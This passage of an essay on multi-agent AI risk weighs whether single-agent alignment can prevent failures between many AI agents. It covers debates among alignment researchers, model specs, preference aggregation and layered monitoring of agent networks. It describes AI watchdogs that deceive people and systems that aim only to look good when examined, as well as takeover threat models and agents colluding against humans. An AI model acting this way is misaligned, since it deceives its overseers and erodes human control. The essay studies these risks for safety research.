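Christiano insisted, however, that every machine in the story is misaligned. None of them is trying to help people and failing because of what the others do. An aligned watchdog would have told people that the sensors were becoming unreliable, whereas the watchdogs in the story frighten or reassure people depending on their training. Developers could in principle find this fault by examining a single system, but it would be hard to detect in one that aims only to look good when examined.

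Christiano didn't present the story as a forecast. It assumes that alignment is somewhat harder, and that society handles AI more competently, than Christiano expected. Christiano has since become more pessimistic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that in November 2026 Christiano thought AI systems might take over within 6 to 12 months and called for a pause until alignment and security were much better. Christiano still regards alignment as a central problem, but a pause would require the kind of coordination between competitors that Critch had asked researchers to study.

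## Whether single-agent alignment can be widened to cover these failures

Critch wanted newcomers to study cooperation among many parties, but some alignment researchers think single-agent alignment can be extended to cover the same dangers. They can argue that loyal agents will work out how to cooperate, that developers can train every agent to consider other people, or that an AI system can treat humanity as a whole as its principal.

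### Leaving cooperation to aligned agents

The case for solving alignment first and leaving the rest to the agents needs four premises:

1. People want to avoid ruinous conflicts with one another.
2. An aligned agent tries to do what its principal wants, so it will try to avoid them too.
3. A capable agent will be better than its principal at negotiating, drafting agreements and designing institutions.
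4. It will have time to do this before anyone makes an irreversible mistake.

In reply to Critch, Christiano suggested that aligned AI systems could help people negotiate and draft agreements. If AI makes society too complicated for people to follow, they will need systems that represent their interests in understanding it. Christiano pointed out that building such a system again means aligning one system with one person.

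Shah's version relies more on existing institutions. Governments, regulators and security services already try to prevent anything that could plausibly cause extinction. Shah thought they had usually managed such problems without much technical research. American institutions supply water and electricity, teach children to read and have avoided nuclear war.

Krueger, co-author of ARCHES, answered that the same institutions were failing on climate change and would not keep up with rapid technological progress. Krueger asked what would happen if everyone woke up a million times smarter tomorrow. Shah conceded that climate change counted against the argument, though perhaps less than Krueger thought. Shah also admitted that almost all of the reasons for optimism depended on there being no such sudden jump. Progress could speed up without undermining them, as long as it was gradual.

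The fourth premise is therefore the weakest. Suppose a company could make its negotiating agent's instructions readable so that others could trust the agent's promises. If the company does this before its rivals, they learn its negotiating limits without revealing their own, so it may reasonably wait. Meanwhile, it might deploy agents whose design prevents their instructions from being made readable later. By the time a wiser assistant recommends openness, those agents may have made threats that nobody can withdraw.

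Greater skill doesn't remove the reasons to bluff or threaten. Myerson and Satterthwaite, like Sourbut and colleagues, proved that losses can occur even between agents that make no mistakes. Skilled agents should be better at designing contracts, but also at judging how far they can push the other side.

In a November 2020 post about research priorities, Critch called it "a terrible idea" to leave questions about group decisions to future AI systems, because people would be less able to check the answers. For example, if an AI system proposes rules for sharing a river among four countries, somebody has to know enough to notice if the rules favour the country upstream.

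Alignment still matters, since a disloyal negotiator could be worse than a clumsy one. But under this argument, the problems between agents remain, and the agents themselves have to solve them.

### Writing other people's interests into each agent

Developers could also train each agent to give some weight to everyone its work affects. Shah suggested that they might use human judgements to make an ordinary language model more cooperative, which would need only the familiar tools of single-agent alignment.

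Developers already ask their models for some consideration of this kind. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the company wants models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining faithful to human intent and oversight. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) lists the values as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Harm minimisation includes considering the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions, and care includes attending to the circumstances of the people affected.

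But those people don't direct the model. OpenAI sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within the limits set by both. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, makes a similar distinction. Under it, Claude should be honest and considerate towards the other party in a negotiation but should not represent that party's interests.

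Such guidance is probably most useful where the harm is obvious, as when a rival emails a proposal to fix prices, and less useful in difficult cases such as tacit collusion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one, and complained that many of its new examples have such clear answers that they don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases.

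A little consideration can nevertheless go a long way. Take the two booking agents that share a server, and suppose each values a booking for the other company at *λ* times a booking for its own. If the other agent limits its requests, then

limiting is worth 95 + 95*λ*, and flooding is worth 100.

If the other agent floods the server, then

limiting is worth 100*λ*, and flooding is worth 5 + 5*λ*.

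In both cases, limiting is better when 95*λ* is more than 5, which means *λ* is above about 0.053. So two agents that care about the other company 6% as much as their own would both limit their requests, and each company would get 95 bookings instead of 5.

Suppose one company switches to an agent with *λ* = 0. That agent floods the server and gets 100 bookings, while the considerate agent keeps limiting its requests and gets none. The considerate agent's owner would do better with a partisan agent too, so both companies may end up back at 5. Something like this happened in the large groups simulated by Willis and colleagues, where most users chose selfish assistants. OpenAI's guidance applies only to its own models, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can try to train the consideration out of it.

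Developers would also have to decide how much consideration an agent should give to people other than its owner. A pricing agent that valued its customers' gains as highly as its owner's profits would sell everything at cost, and few shopkeepers would use it. An agent that gave customers too little consideration would keep overcharging them. Two considerate agents can still disagree in a negotiation about which split is fair.

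Partisan agents won't always win, because their owners may face fines or lose customers' trust. Claude Opus 5.5 showed that a developer can sell an agent that refuses to join cartels. An agent could also be considerate only towards agents that reciprocate, if it could identify them. Or governments could require a minimum of consideration from every agent on the market, so that nobody loses business by providing it. Both remedies depend on other parties, so one developer can't supply them by writing better instructions.

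Critch doubted that serving each user more faithfully would make society safer, and compared it to turning up the volume on everybody at once. Critch wanted agents that fit into society as well as serve it, meaning that outsiders can see what the agents are doing and whether it is fair. An agent might be instructed to act openly and fairly, but its developer would also have to build it so that outsiders could check that it does.

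### Taking humanity as the principal

If the trouble comes from having many principals, perhaps AI systems should have only one, humanity. For this to work, someone has to combine people's wishes into a single goal, build that goal into a system, and persuade everyone else to accept it.

Combining the wishes is already hard with two people. Suppose an AI system must decide what to build on a piece of land, and Ann and Ben have each scored the options:

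| | Ann | Ben | Total | Total with Ben's scores doubled | Total with Ben's scores halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Park** | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| **Market** | 7 | 4 | 11 | 15 | 9 |
| **Car park** | 0 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 5 |

Doubling or halving Ben's scores doesn't change what he wants, since he would still make all the same choices, including between gambles. But it does change the winner from the market to the car park or the park. The scores describe only how Ben compares the options, so we can't use them to compare his wishes with Ann's.

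The economist John Harsanyi proved, roughly, that if a system reasons consistently about risk and never passes up a Pareto improvement, it must act as if it maximises some weighted sum of people's scores. The weights could be almost anything. The designer could give everybody the same scale from 0 to 10, but this treats a mild preference like a desperate need. Other options are to equalise how widely each person's scores vary, or to maximise the product of people's gains. These rules express different ideas of fairness, and the people who lose under one of them may have good reason to prefer another.

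People may also misreport their wishes. If the system adds up the scores and breaks ties by tossing a coin, Ben gains by giving the market 0. The park and the car park then tie at 10, and a 50% chance of the car park is worth 5 to Ben, more than the 4 he would get from the market.

Vanessa Kosoy, who researches the mathematics of alignment, thought the most natural way AI could come to serve everyone was through a system that collects and combines people's wishes, if designers could make it fair and hard to manipulate. Christiano thought this outcome was fairly unlikely. He also thought that even if a state had AI systems aligned with it, it probably shouldn't let a formula run by those systems replace it.

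OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, not one for its models to pursue autonomously. It also favours giving many people access to AI over concentrating control of it in a few hands. A safety reason for this restraint is that a model with its own theory of what humanity needs could overrule its user whenever they disagreed. But if developers follow OpenAI's example, their models will keep serving many separate users.

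Suppose two companies nevertheless build systems to serve humanity. One system weights people's wishes in a way that favours the park, and the other in a way that favours the car park. Both can be said to have humanity as their principal, but their goals conflict and they must bargain over the land. AI systems with explicit goals might settle this by merging, perhaps by building a joint successor that pursues a weighted mixture of their goals, but they would still have to agree on the weights. Even two systems with the same goal could fail to coordinate or make the same mistake.

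Using one system for everyone would remove conflict between systems. Critch objected that many people would oppose such a concentration of power, and that a world that depends on one system would have a single point of failure. If the designers got the weights wrong, there would be no rival system to limit the damage.

### If general intelligence arrives as a network

Aligning a system with anyone, even humanity, requires a system that somebody can identify, test and train. *Distributional AGI Safety*, by Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025), argues that there may be no such system. The paper defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task people routinely do. In its "patchwork AGI" hypothesis, this ability first appears in a group of agents, none of which has it alone.

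For example, one agent might take an order for a financial report and ask a second to search for news and company filings. A third might extract the figures and a fourth might write code to analyse the trends, before the first assembles the report. Businesses have a reason to divide work this way because the most capable models cost too much for most tasks, and a cheaper specialist is often good enough. Shared communication standards make it easier for agents to find specialists and pass work to them.

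Such a network could become generally intelligent gradually as it gained new skills, or suddenly when somebody added a better program for distributing the work. People might not notice, because there would be no single new model to test. Tomašev and colleagues suggest looking for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information.

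In December 2025, Tomašev and colleagues wrote that most models managed only software tasks that take people less than three hours. By late 2026, the strongest models often finished tasks that take people a day or more, so general intelligence may arrive in a single model after all. The argument from cost still holds, because a business has no reason to pay for a highly capable general model to read invoices. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a later stage, in which many generally intelligent agents combine into something far more capable, such as a fully automated corporation. On that account, networks matter even if a single model reaches general intelligence first.

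Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of defence: the design of the markets in which agents trade, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Single-agent alignment would contribute mostly to the safety of each agent. The market design would include keeping agents in an enclosure separate from the open internet, the financial system and critical infrastructure. Agents would get outside information only through approved channels, and people would check their output before it affected anything outside the enclosure.

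The layers are much stronger if they fail independently, as Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge. If each of four layers misses one danger in ten and their failures are unrelated, only one danger in 10,000 gets past them all, but if they all have the same blind spots, one in ten gets through. Today's models make correlated errors, so using AI systems for several of the layers could be a mistake. The enclosure also seems late for some uses, since the automated data collectors that overloaded code-hosting sites were already working on the open internet. Having humans check every output would sacrifice much of the speed that makes agents attractive, so businesses would be tempted to leave the enclosure.

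*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026), a plan for governing economies of AI agents, acknowledges that verifying the safety of each agent doesn't assure the safety of the whole system. Its design monitors single agents and pairs but can't detect a larger group that is becoming generally intelligent. Twenty agents form 190 pairs but more than a million larger groups, so inspectors couldn't simply check them all.

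Tomašev and colleagues suggest that dealing with a network that forms among many companies' agents is more like governing a system than aligning a single agent with someone's values.

### Critch's ranking of research areas

These arguments affect which problems researchers should work on. In the 2020 post, Critch scored ten existing areas of AI research on how much further work in them would help prevent human extinction or something equally bad. The post also scored how neglected each area was and would probably be in 2030. All scores are out of ten, and Critch called them entirely subjective:

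| Area | What it studies | Helpfulness | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Interpretability** | Making AI systems' reasoning understandable | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| **Accountability** | Making AI systems and their makers answerable | 8 | 7 | 5 |
| **Computational social choice** | Using algorithms to make group decisions | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| **Human-robot interaction** | How people and machines work together | 6 | 4 | 3 |
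| **Fairness** | Preventing unfair automated decisions | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| **Side-effect minimisation** | Avoiding unintended harm during a task | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| **Agent foundations** | The basic theory of agents and their decisions | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| **Multi-agent reinforcement learning** | Training agents that interact | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| **Preference learning** | Learning what people want | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| **Robustness** | Coping with conditions unlike those in training | 1 | 3 | 1 |

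Preference learning is central to alignment, but Critch gave it one of the two lowest scores. He expected companies to fund it anyway because they want products that people like. He also thought that progress in alignment would bring powerful systems into use sooner and leave less time for treaties, much as ARCHES had argued.

The ranking doesn't always put research on many agents above research on one. Multi-agent reinforcement learning scored 2, because Critch expected companies to use it mainly to run fleets of fast-moving machines. Interpretability usually concerns a single system but scored 8, partly because institutions may find it easier to cooperate if they can see how one another's AI systems work.

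Critch thought technical research could help most by preparing for "governance demands", meaning social and political pressure on companies to make AI behave in certain ways. A company can resist such a demand by insisting that nobody knows how to meet it, but this is harder if researchers have already published a method.

Computational social choice scored highly because Critch expected that algorithms would have to hold other algorithms accountable, using rules that someone would need to have worked out beforehand. He thought that once companies could align powerful systems with individual users, they would come under pressure to sell those systems widely, and that society would then become too fast and complicated for people to monitor.

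Christiano disagreed with Critch about how alignment research affects deployment. Critch thought, roughly, that a company releases a system once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, so research that improves reliability mainly brings the release forward. Christiano thought it more plausible that the company waits until reliability and speed add up to enough, in which case the same research lets it release a slower but more reliable system. He later observed that the boards in Critch's Production Web accept less reliable systems because those systems can do more, which seems to fit Christiano's model better.

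Besides improving institutions directly, Christiano favoured making AI better at the tasks that help people guide society.

One reader used Critch's own standard to criticize the ranking, arguing that alignment research also makes demands easier to enforce, starting with the demand that companies not sell systems that do things nobody wants. That seems right, and preference learning probably deserved a higher score for it. Another warned that demands for accountability can be unjust or useless, as when established companies shape regulations to keep out competitors. Critch agreed that researchers should support only legitimate demands.

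Even Krueger rejected one of the ranking's premises. He expected that commercial incentives would not solve single-agent alignment well enough or soon enough. If he is right, alignment research is more valuable than Critch rated it, however large the risks from interactions between agents.

Shah compared the two priorities in more detail in 2020. Shah put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong aims at 10%, assuming no extra effort from people who give special weight to the long-term future, and thought the dangers from interactions and social structure were about equally important. The effective altruism movement was putting 10 to 100 times as much effort into alignment as into these other dangers, which was a reason to work on the latter. But alignment was a better-defined technical problem, so Shah expected each hour of work on it to achieve more, and remained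 quite uncertain overall. In 2021 Shah leaned towards alignment for technical researchers, but thought that a person's own interest in the subject mattered more than the difference between the two priorities.

Christiano suspected that most of the disagreement came from different estimates of the various risks. Nobody had good evidence for those estimates in 2020, which is probably why the exchange settled so little.

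### Cooperation that excludes people

Research on cooperation could also make things worse. Dafoe and colleagues worried mainly about groups that cooperate against outsiders and agents that learn to make better threats. Critch worried that the outsiders might be people in general. Even research on peaceful cooperation between rival agents could help groups of machines work together without humans, who might gradually lose influence to machines that cooperate faster and better.

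How much this matters depends on whether single-agent alignment succeeds. Kosoy noted that if that alignment is flawed, people might be safer with AI systems that are bad at coordinating. Ten disloyal agents that can't trust one another may be easier to control than ten that can, so the alignment-first view has a strong case on this point.

However, keeping agents bad at cooperation has drawbacks. Groups whose agents cooperate well will tend to outcompete groups whose agents don't, so a cautious developer might only give an advantage to a less careful one. If the agents are loyal, poor cooperation also makes conflicts between their principals more likely.

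Christiano thought that better cooperation, like greater intelligence, helps people deal with problems but also brings future problems closer, since human activity causes most of them. He considered improving cooperation more promising than giving people bigger brains, but less promising than making their beliefs more accurate. Critch agreed with this comparison but added that more accurate predictions don't always help, because some beliefs are self-fulfilling, as when two countries each become convinced that the other will break a treaty.

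The risk is probably smaller for tools that help people cooperate. Shah was most enthusiastic about these, partly because they could help with so many human disputes. A translation program that helps two governments understand each other does little to help their AI systems form a coalition against them. An agent that can bind itself to secret agreements with other agents is much riskier, even if its developer built it to prevent wars.
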